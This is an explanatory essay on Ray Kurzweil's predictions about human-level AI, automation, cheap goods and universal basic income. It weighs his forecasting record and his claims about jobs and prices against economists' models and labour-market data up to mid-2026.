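# Ray Kurzweil on AI, jobs, abundance and universal basic income

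## Kurzweil's forecasts and how his view of work developed

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has published dated forecasts about technology since 1990. He expects AI to match people at every cognitive task by 2029 and to make most goods very cheap after that. He has long argued that automation leaves people with more and better-paid work, and by 2018 he was also predicting that everyone would receive an income in the 2030s, whether or not they had a job. Economists have long studied automation, prices and cash payments, and many doubt at least one of these claims.

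Kurzweil graduated from MIT in 1970. At 26 he developed software that could read print in any typeface, and turned it into a machine that read aloud to blind people. A music synthesizer followed ten years later, according to Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026), a newsletter by his business partner Peter Diamandis. His best-known books include *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He has worked on language technology at Google as a principal researcher and "AI Visionary". He is also chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

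Kurzweil began forecasting to time his inventions better. Around 1980, he started collecting data on how fast components were improving so that he could design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. He argued in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that most inventions fail because they come too early or too late.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design (*The Singularity is Nearer*). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he also argues that as computing gives better value, people invest more in improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to transistors, and later to integrated circuits.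 Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits, the fifth technique in his series, which starts with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census.

Kurzweil prefers to measure computing by the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The 2024 book charts the best value available from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale covering at least seventeen powers of ten. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which on such a scale means steady doubling. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months.

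This is very fast, but slower than he once expected. In 2001 he put the doubling time at one year and thought it was still getting shorter. At one doubling a year, computing per dollar would have grown about 262,000-fold in eighteen years. The two data series differ (the older one followed 49 famous machines), but the extra acceleration he called "double" exponential growth is hard to see in the newer chart. The 2001 essay's forecast of ever-faster economic growth depended on that extra acceleration.

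Kurzweil also restricts the law to information technologies. In 2010 he observed that razors had gone from one blade to two to four, and said that critics who ask where the eight-blade razor is miss the point, because a razor is not an information technology. Much of the later dispute about prices is over how much of a household's spending goes to things like computing and how much goes to things like razors.

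### 2029, the 2030s and 2045

Kurzweil first published his 2029 date for human-level machine intelligence in 1999, by extending the growth trend in computing power. The method assumes that enough computing power, with software improving alongside it, will produce that intelligence. He thought even large errors about the brain would not move the date much. In 2001 he calculated that if neurons were a thousand times more complex than he supposed, machines would reach the brain's capacity only about nine years later, and that a millionfold error would add 17 years. Those short delays depend on double exponential growth. If computing power instead doubled at a constant rate, every sixteen months, the delays would be about 13 and 27 years.

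His definition of "human level" has varied. In 2018 his test for 2029 was the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. By October 2024 he was telling Diamandis that the machine would have to equal or beat any human at anything, according to the machine transcripts in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). The difference matters greatly for employment, because software could pass the Turing test without affecting most jobs, but if a system equalled the best person in every occupation, employers would have few reasons to hire anyone, apart from cost or customers' preferences.

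Kurzweil expects people to begin merging with machines in the 2030s. Robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers in the cloud, and people will no longer notice whether an answer came from their neurons or from software. By 2045, he predicts, this will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold. He calls this expansion the Singularity, a metaphor from physics for a change so large that nobody can yet predict what comes after it.

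Kurzweil's 2029 date used to look eccentric. He recalls that several hundred experts came to a conference at Stanford in 2000 to discuss it, and that about 80% of them agreed it would happen but expected it to take a hundred years. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which LifeArchitect also transcribed, he said that some people now expected it sooner than he did. As of late 2026, the date is well within the range of current forecasts. His forecast of brain connections in the 2030s has much less support, and it depends on advances in surgery, materials and biology that faster chips alone won't bring.

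### The forecasting record

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his record, usually as 86%, a figure that comes from his own scoring. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups. He used "essentially correct" for predictions that had not yet come true but that he thought were only a few years away, arguing that the book had made its predictions by decade.

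Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He counted as true a prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, because they carried phones in shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. The total also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier count in which he found 108 predictions in the same book and passed 102 of them. He does admit misses. When Lev-Ram (2017) asked him for one in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, he named self-driving cars, which he had expected by 2009, though he added that this prediction was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones existed.

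Outsiders have graded Kurzweil's predictions more harshly. Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each on a five-point scale from true to false (*Assessing Kurzweil*). He later described the results as "roughly evenly divided between right and wrong" in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, and thought this was pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead. This is a fair judgment, since specific claims about technology a decade away mostly fail and getting half of them right takes skill. But that record is a much weaker reason to trust Kurzweil's next date than an 86% success rate would be.

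Alex Knapp, a writer at *Forbes*, judged most of the same predictions wrong. The New Atlantis, reporting Knapp's review, highlighted Kurzweil's prediction that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion through 2009, with prices falling well beyond the computer industry. Instead, there was a deep recession that year. This miss is more relevant to his present claims about abundance than his correct predictions about gadgets are, although a single miss proves little. A reader who had graded some of the predictions commented under Armstrong's results that Kurzweil tended to expect too much change in hardware and biology and did better on software. If that is right, his 2029 date is more plausible than his forecast of brain connections soon afterwards.

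### From better jobs to a life without one

Kurzweil wrote little about employment in his 2001 essay. He said that for two centuries automation had removed jobs at the bottom of the "skill ladder" and created better-paid ones at the top, and that people had kept up through more schooling. In 2005 he went further and expected machines to take over virtually all routine work, mental and physical, within a couple of decades. He expected people to still create intellectual property and provide personal services to one another.

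In October 2012, Vivek Wadhwa, a colleague at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, asked him by e-mail where the new jobs would come from. Wadhwa published the exchange in *Ray Kurzweil on the future workforce* (2012). Kurzweil replied that a forecaster in 1900 could not have named the jobs of 2000 either. Wadhwa objected that earlier generations had decades to adjust, and Kurzweil answered that people now have faster tools for adapting too. He expected people to spend the time they gained learning and creating, partly to gain the skills that new jobs would need. He also gave an early version of his abundance argument, that people would print clothes and parts of houses from free designs and so meet their basic needs cheaply. Wadhwa hoped he was right. Two years later, in *We're heading into a jobless future, no matter what the government does* (2014), Wadhwa had given up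 that hope and sided with Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who had observed that the new technologies produce far more output with far fewer people.

Kurzweil was still predicting new jobs in September 2017, when he told Lev-Ram that for every job machines eliminate, "we're going to create more jobs at the top of the skill ladder". He conceded that this was politically difficult because nobody can describe the work that will replace the jobs drivers will obviously lose. Less than seven months later, at the TED conference in Vancouver, he forecast a universal basic income that people could live on very well, as Axios' *Ray Kurzweil* (2018) reported.

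*The Singularity Is Nearer* has a full chapter on employment, "The Future of Jobs: Good or Bad?". In an essay from about the same time, *Technology will let us fully realize our humanity*, Kurzweil wrote that once AI makes most goods and services almost free, "the need to structure our lives around jobs will fade away". As in 2012, he expects people to fill their time with learning, but its purpose has changed. He now complains that schools teach children to study for the sake of a job, and looks forward to people learning for its own sake.

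In his most recent statements, Kurzweil talks less about employment than about merging with machines. In Barcelona in 2025, the moderator asked what people would do with very long lives if AI did much of their work. Kurzweil replied that the moderator was treating people and AI as separate things when they are going to become one. He spoke about the merger again at MIT that October, along with medicine and longevity, according to MIT News. Diamandis invited 100 people to a private five-hour conversation with Kurzweil at MIT on 4 May 2026. The agenda included what happens to work and purpose once machines do knowledge work better than humans, but the discussion was to be confidential, according to the invitation.

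Kurzweil's emphasis has moved from better jobs to a good life that does not depend on having a job. He does not present this as a change of mind in any of these statements, and the short gap between the 2017 interview and the TED forecast suggests that he held both views at once. The two views can fit together, since people who merge with AI may keep moving up the skill ladder, while a basic income would support those who are between jobs or would rather not move up. His older argument about new jobs is weakest between 2029, when he expects machines to be able to do everything people can, and whenever the merger arrives, because a machine could learn the new jobs too.

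### Four economic terms and three questions

Wadhwa feared what economists call *technological unemployment*, a lasting loss of work because machines replace labour faster than new uses for labour appear. A weaver who loses a job to automation and finds another within a year is not technologically unemployed in this sense, because the loss is temporary.

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. If a bakery buys an oven that lets the same staff bake twice as many loaves in the same hours, its labour productivity doubles. The staff may not earn more as a result, so economists also track the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as ovens, software and buildings. A country's output per hour can rise a lot while its labour share falls, and then most of the gain goes to owners.

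A *universal basic income*, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every person, regardless of need and with no requirement to work. Unemployment benefit, by contrast, goes only to people without jobs and usually requires them to look for one.

Kurzweil and the economists disagree on three questions. The first is whether new jobs will replace the ones AI takes, as they did after farm and factory work shrank, since this time machines may be able to do the new jobs too. The second is whether cheap computing will make food, housing and medicine cheap, or mainly things that consist of information. The third is whether, if AI produces great wealth with little labour, governments will share it in the 2030s by giving everyone an income they can live on.

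## Will new jobs replace the jobs that AI takes?

Kurzweil begins his case for new jobs by arguing that our inability to name them is no evidence that they won't exist. He told Lev-Ram in 2017 that a good forecaster in 1900 could have warned an American audience that farm work would fall from 38% of jobs to 2% by 2015, and factory work from 25% to 9%. The audience would have expected mass unemployment, and the forecaster could not have named the better jobs that were coming, because nobody had invented them yet.

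Five years earlier, he had written to Wadhwa that automation "always eliminates more jobs than it creates" if one looks only at the trade being automated. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed the new machinery in the early nineteenth century, saw only their own trade, but the new jobs, he said, came from greater prosperity and from industries they could not see.

### The record since 1900

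The farm figures are about right. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) put agriculture at 40% of US employment at the start of the twentieth century and less than 2% today. Kurzweil's factory figures are less consistent. In 2012 he told Wadhwa that factory work had fallen from a third of jobs to 3%, but in 2017 he put it at 9%.

He is also right that a larger share of the population now works for pay. The 1900 census counted about 29 million people with an occupation, or 38% of the population. In 2015, about 149 million Americans had jobs, or 46%. Smaller families and women's move into paid work explain much of that rise, so automation accounts for only part of it.

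Kurzweil overstates the growth in pay. In his 2025 Barcelona talk, which LifeArchitect transcribed, he said Americans make ten times as much as they did a century ago, after inflation, which would require growth of 2.3% a year. Output per person rose about sevenfold between 1929 and 2024, or roughly 2% a year, according to official figures. Most workers' pay has grown more slowly than output in recent decades. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, only the top tenth of earners have seen their wages grow nearly as fast as productivity since the late 1970s.

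Many economists accept the process Kurzweil describes. David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds explain that when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker gets more done on the others. Higher productivity also raises incomes, and people spend the money on things other workers make.

Entirely new occupations appear as well. Autor and other co-authors compared the Census Bureau's lists of job titles across decades and found that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America used this figure to argue that economies have always overcome such disruptions through invention. Some of the new occupations are among the most highly skilled, as Kurzweil's argument requires. Autor (2024) lists oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers among the highly paid workers whose jobs exist only because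 of earlier innovations.

### Who gets the new jobs, and what they pay

New work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old work. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became computer programmers. In early industrial Britain, a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 as power looms spread, according to Knowable Magazine. The factory workers who tended those looms earned about 120 pence and saw little real wage growth between 1806 and 1835. Autor and Thompson say working-class living standards took five decades to start rising, so Kurzweil's reply to the Luddites is true mainly of their grandchildren.

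Kurzweil also expects the new work to be more plentiful and better paid, but it may be only one of these. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of US clerk whose routine tasks computers have taken over since about 1980. For accounting clerks, software took over the filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, so wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and tracking systems took over the calculations and left them the counting and stocking, which most people can do. Employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

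The two economists found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Pay rose when automation removed the simpler tasks and fell when it removed the expert ones, and employment tended to move in the opposite direction from pay. If AI takes mostly expert tasks, many more people may be able to do parts of a lawyer's or doctor's job, for less than lawyers and doctors earn now.

In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, automation lowers the demand for labour by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks that people do better than machines raise it. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that automation cut US labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks added back 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss grew to 0.70% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. Acemoglu argues that automation has not raised productivity or created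 jobs enough to offset the losses, according to *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024).

This is the most damaging historical evidence against Kurzweil, because the first forty years fit his account almost perfectly and the next thirty don't. But Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the figures from changes in each industry's labour share rather than observing the tasks themselves, so anything else that lowered the labour share could look like automation. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute instead blame weak pay on the decline of unions, a low minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. They note that in the late 1990s, productivity grew quickly as the internet spread, while unemployment was low and most workers got real raises. If they are right, AI is no special threat to jobs, but workers will need bargaining power to get the better pay that Kurzweil promises.

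### Can people adapt fast enough?

To support his objection about speed, Wadhwa wrote in 2012 that the mobile "app economy" had so far created only about 500,000 jobs, far too few for everyone technology would displace in the next decade. To support his reply that people now adapt faster too, Kurzweil pointed to how fast the web was spreading through Africa and how quickly Asia had adapted.

Kurzweil returned to apps in his 2024 book, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*. Apple's store had fewer than 100,000 apps in 2008 and around 4.5 million by 2017. These figures are for apps, but Wadhwa had asked about jobs. Learning to use the web is also much easier than learning an occupation well enough to earn a living from it. Kurzweil's reply would be stronger if AI let beginners do skilled work after a few weeks. But then, like the inventory clerks, they would have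 plenty of jobs and falling pay.

The timeline in the book's chapter on jobs makes the problem of speed harder. According to the Cato Institute's review, Kurzweil cites a 2023 McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63% of working time in developed economies. He argues that half of this automation could happen by 2030 if firms adopt AI quickly. The reviewer objects that McKinsey expected this only in 2045. But according to Allwork.Space (2023), 2045 was the midpoint of McKinsey's range for automating half of today's work activities. The range ran from 2030 to 2060, and Kurzweil chose the earliest date.

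McKinsey's percentage is an upper limit. In Fast Company, McKinsey called it a "theoretical potential" and said that much of the economic gain would come only if the affected workers moved to other work. Whether they would is the point in dispute, so the forecast can't settle it. In November 2025, McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 57% of US work hours, according to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025). This is lower than the 2023 estimate even though AI had improved a great deal, probably because McKinsey used a different method and a different set of countries.

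Kurzweil's fast scenario would be far quicker than anything in his 1900 example. If machines took over half of the 63%, or 31.5% of all working time, between 2023 and 2030, they would take about 4.5 percentage points a year. Farming's share of jobs fell by 36 points in 115 years, or 0.3 points a year, so the new change would be about fourteen times as fast. New job titles took 78 years to cover 60% of workers, or about 0.8 points a year. These comparisons are rough, because hours are not jobs and displaced people can also move into existing occupations. Even so, Kurzweil's reply to Wadhwa works only if people retrain many times faster than they used to.

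Kurzweil concedes in the book that many displaced workers will be unable to retrain quickly, and he wants a stronger safety net for those who can't retrain at all. When Diamandis asked him in October 2024 about job losses over the next three years, Kurzweil replied that language models would soon code as well as professionals and that the dislocation would come "very, very quickly".

### If machines can do every task

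Farm workers' children could move into factories and offices because these had many tasks that no machine could do. Autor and Thompson explain that such tasks lasted so long because, until recently, engineers had to spell out every step a machine followed, and people can't spell out how they recognise a face or make a persuasive argument. Modern AI learns to do such things from examples.

Kurzweil's 2029 date therefore undermines his thought experiment. The forecaster in 1900 could safely promise new jobs without naming them because any new job would need people, but nobody can make that promise about 2035 if Kurzweil's date is right. Kurzweil seems to see that AI is different. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that early factories replaced craft skills with simpler ones and later technology demanded more skill, whereas AI removes people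 from many kinds of work altogether.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh model how automation could affect wages. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If automation is slow enough, investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages can rise indefinitely. If machines become able to do every task that people can, wages collapse. Wages may start falling before then if automation outpaces investment.

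An employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Suppose the machine costs $20 an hour and its cost halves every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gives for computing. After four years, the most a person could earn for that work would be $2.50 an hour. The limit would fall more slowly if chips, robots or electricity stayed scarce, and it would not apply where customers insisted on a human being.

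In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Korinek estimated that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. The rest involves at least some physical work, so automating it also requires robots. Software that equalled people at every mental task in 2029 would therefore still leave a lot of human work for a while. Korinek said workers now receive about two-thirds of what the economy produces, and he expects that share to shrink as AI and robots, which count as capital, replace them.

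Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expects machines to do most jobs eventually, but he thought it could take centuries. Responding to a book by the AI writer Calum Chace, Hanson wrote that people had said "this time is different" in every automation boom, and that their main evidence had always been impressive demonstrations. He offered to bet $5,000 against $100 that AI would not reach full human-level common sense within ten years.

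Hanson was right about the earlier booms, but his timetable now looks much too long, at least for office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time, and AI has improved a lot since then. Hanson's point about demonstrations still holds, because firms can take years to reorganise their work around something AI can already do in a test.

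Kurzweil's main answer is that people will not have to compete with AI because they will merge with it. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he dates the brain connections for this merger to the late 2030s, so workers would first spend most of a decade competing with machines that equal them at everything.

The merger might not restore their wages either. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part of a person's mind to provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological part. An employer could rent that kind of capacity without hiring the person, and most of the income would go to whoever owned the computers. Merged people could still earn a good wage if their brains added something the machines lacked, and they could live off the machines if they owned them. But even if they are far more capable than people are today, as Kurzweil expects, their pay won't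 rise as a result if a machine alone is just as capable and costs less.

### The US labour market up to mid-2026

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found no evidence in the records of the payroll company ADP that AI had caused widespread job losses in the United States by June 2026. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Several other studies they cite also found no widespread decline in employment in exposed occupations.

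Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. The 2025 versions of the study put the gap at 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the measure used here, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

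Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, so a count of layoffs would not show it. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use AI more as an aid to their own work, employment is flat or rising.

Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP data overrepresent big firms and occupations exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the team's firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of model since the team improved the data.

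Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) reject the study's explanation. Other explanations include the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford economists' reply, argues that higher rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody has yet measured how much.

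The gap partly fits Kurzweil's skill ladder. Employment has grown for experienced workers in occupations that depend on practical knowledge, and has fallen for young workers in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge. Kurzweil says people have kept up with machines for two centuries by getting more schooling. But schools mostly teach textbook knowledge, and people usually gain practical knowledge in junior jobs, which firms are now filling less often in occupations exposed to AI.

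## Will AI make most goods cheap?

Lower wages would matter less if the things people buy became much cheaper. Kurzweil expects radical abundance, with food, housing, clothing, energy and medicine so cheap that everyone can have plenty. He argues that information technology gets about 50% cheaper every year, and that as AI spreads, the value of every product will come from the information it contains. Ordinary goods should then get cheaper the way computing does. In his 2025 Barcelona talk, transcribed by LifeArchitect, he said that music has already gone from records to data files, and he expects housing and clothing to follow.

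In his 2005 book, Kurzweil imagined tiny robots that could assemble almost anything. People would pay only for the raw materials and the software design, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book. With the free designs he described to Wadhwa in 2012, they would pay only for the raw materials. In his 2024 book, he writes that by the late 2020s vertical farming will make food prices plummet and 3D printing will end housing shortages, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

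Solar cells are Kurzweil's best example outside computing. He said in Barcelona that their cost per watt had dropped 99.7% since 1975. That is remarkable for a manufactured object, but over fifty years it comes to about 11% a year, far short of 50%. Computing prices have also fallen by less than 50% a year. He put the gain in computing per dollar since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, which works out to a price drop of about 37% a year.

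His medical example has a similar weakness. "We found the COVID vaccine in two days," he told the audience. Designing the molecule was largely an information problem, but companies then spent most of 2020 testing the vaccine on tens of thousands of volunteers and preparing to manufacture it.

### What cheap computing does to a household budget

Suppose a household spends $30 on things that halve in price every year and $70 on things whose prices don't change. After one year the same basket costs $85 instead of $100, and after ten years it costs $70.03. Most of the saving comes in the first three years, and the bill can't fall below $70 however fast computing improves.

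Kurzweil therefore has to argue that the $70 will become information too. Some of it may, but this is harder for a house. Even if a printer puts up the walls from a free design, the buyer still pays for land, cement, wiring and the people who install the wiring.

He could reply that robots will do the labour. Korinek estimates that workers receive about two-thirds of what the economy produces. If robots did all the work behind the $70 at almost no cost, about $23 would remain for land, energy, materials and profit. That would transform most people's lives. But it requires robots to be cheap as well as computing, and landowners could charge more once their tenants had money to spare.

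The $70 could also rise. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries whose productivity barely grows tend to become more expensive. A string quartet still needs four players, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

### Why substitution decides the matter

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, tested the accelerationist case in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He cites Kurzweil but uses "singularity" to mean economic growth that keeps speeding up without limit. Most of the data in his January 2017 draft end between 2012 and 2015.

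Nordhaus agrees with Kurzweil about computing. He writes that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. That figure is probably the growth in computing per dollar, which would mean that costs fell by about 35% a year. A 53% annual fall would have cut costs by 24 powers of ten over the period, but the scale of his chart covers only 16. But he objects that "the economy does not run on bits alone", because production also needs labour, energy and materials.

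In his account, the outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people or firms switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1% relative to other goods. If people respond by buying 1% more computing relative to those goods, the elasticity is one, and computing keeps the same share of their spending. That share grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one, because in the second case people buy more computing but not enough to make up for the lower price.

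Small differences in this number have large effects over time. If computing halves in price every year for ten years, an elasticity of 1.25 would raise its share of the $100 budget from 30% to about 71%. An elasticity of 0.5 would cut its share to about 1%, and the household's living standard would then depend almost entirely on how fast everything else improved. Even with the higher elasticity, rent would not fall. The household would be better off because it had chosen to buy much more computing and less of other things.

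Nordhaus examined official US data on 89 kinds of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, so the elasticity was below one. This slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year. Information goods and services, such as telephones and internet access, took a growing share as their prices fell, as Kurzweil would expect. But when Nordhaus analysed the six information sectors statistically, he found no consistent sign of an elasticity above one.

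### Nordhaus's six tests

Computing could also make food and housing cheap by changing how firms produce them. In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labour with information capital, such as computers and software, whose quality improves at a steady rate *h*. If the elasticity between the two is above one, capital gradually takes over production. Output then grows each year at a rate of about

*h* + *s* × (*Y*/*K*),

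where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *Y* is output and *K* is the quantity of capital. Better computers raise output per unit of capital, *Y*/*K*, so the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Nordhaus ran the model with a fixed workforce, computers that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soared, because people in this model never become completely replaceable, but workers' share of income shrank towards zero. With an elasticity below one, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth.

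He then looked for six signs that the US economy was on the explosive path. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows three of them, along with other indicators.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Unclear, close to one | Not tracked |
| Faster growth in output from the same labour and capital | No. Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | No break from recent levels |
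| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Still rising |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Not tracked |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century from dominance | Software and R&D share still rising |
| Unmeasured computing gains visible in other industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Not tracked |

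The reasoning behind the last test is that if statisticians had missed much of the improvement in the computers airlines buy, airlines would seem to produce far more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found spectacular productivity growth in only one industry, computers and electronics, where it was 8% a year.

The model depends most on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and economists disagree about its value. Nordhaus's own estimates run from about 0.5 to 1.3, depending on the period and on whether he allows for a steady trend in technology. *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (Chilarescu, 2021) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy, which would rule out the explosive growth in Nordhaus's model.

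Nordhaus extended the trends for the two signs that did appear. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income, and at the recent pace the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share has further to rise. It was only 6 or 7% of the capital stock in his 2015 draft, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, a reprinted *Financial Times* column. He concluded that the singularity is not near, though he calls that conclusion tentative in the published version.

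These tests are good at detecting a boom that has already begun but much worse at predicting one, because Nordhaus extrapolates linearly from a process that would speed up if his model were right. AI could also change the elasticity. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. If machines learn to do whole jobs, as Kurzweil expects, the elasticity over the past seventy years will be a poor guide to the elasticity over the next ten.

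Hanson accepted the tests in *Failed Singularity Model*, his comment on the 2015 draft, and concluded that the model had failed them. But he called it "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

Economists have since built other models. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms use data to automate, and the economy generates more data as it grows. Data or capital alone can produce only finite growth, but together they reinforce each other until output becomes unbounded in finite time. Nordhaus assumed that capital would keep improving at a steady rate, whereas in this model the improvement comes from the economy itself. This makes explosive growth easier to explain, but the result is theoretical and doesn't provide the better fit to the data that Hanson asked for.

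### Forecasts and outcomes

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, the rate he described as the Federal Reserve's "speed limit", and that long-term growth would keep accelerating. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. According to FAI, Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

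The economist Arnold Kling worked out what Kurzweil's ideas implied for incomes in *Kurzweilomics* (2005). Kurzweil had argued that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade. Kling inferred that productivity growth would double every decade too. It was 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, so it would be 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Output per worker would then grow more than sevenfold by 2025, and average income would rise from $35,000 to over $250,000 in 2005 purchasing power.

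This calculation was defensible at the time, since productivity had grown by about 3.8% a year from 2001 to 2004. But by official figures, output per person grew by less than a third after inflation between 2005 and 2025. At that rate, Kling's $35,000 would have become about $45,000. The error may be in Kling's inference rather than in Kurzweil's view of technology, because innovation can speed up in computing without doing so in the rest of the economy.

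US productivity growth slowed after 2004. Output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries the paper covers.

AI had not clearly changed this by mid-2026. In July, two of the 12 indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were among the neutral ones. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, were continuing long upward trends. Growth exceeded an annual rate of 3.5% in the second and third quarters of 2025, but FAI calculated that even a quarter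 of growth at a 5% annual rate would be within the normal range.

A productivity boom could still come, even though there hasn't been one so far. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that we should expect slow productivity growth early on, while firms are still reorganising around a new technology. If so, Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s could still prove right, but the delay doesn't change the fact that his forecast for the years after 2001 was wrong.

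### Free products that GDP leaves out

Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth has slowed and calls it a puzzle. In his 2024 book, which FAI quotes at length, he answers that GDP misses several trillion dollars of value because it counts only what people pay. In 1963, MIT paid about $3.1 million, or $30 million in 2023 dollars, for the IBM 7094 computer he used as a student. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

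Computing power is a poor measure of value. At the IBM computer's price per unit of computing power, a single phone would be worth trillions of dollars. People would pay a lot for their first useful computer and much less for each further improvement. FAI considers this a more natural explanation of why so much extra computing has added so little to GDP.

His Facebook example is closer to *consumer surplus*, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. He assumes that about 72% of America's 258 million adults spent 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020. Valuing their time at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, he gets $287 billion a year. By the same method, he values all social media at over $1 trillion a year, compared with $36.1 billion in advertising revenue.

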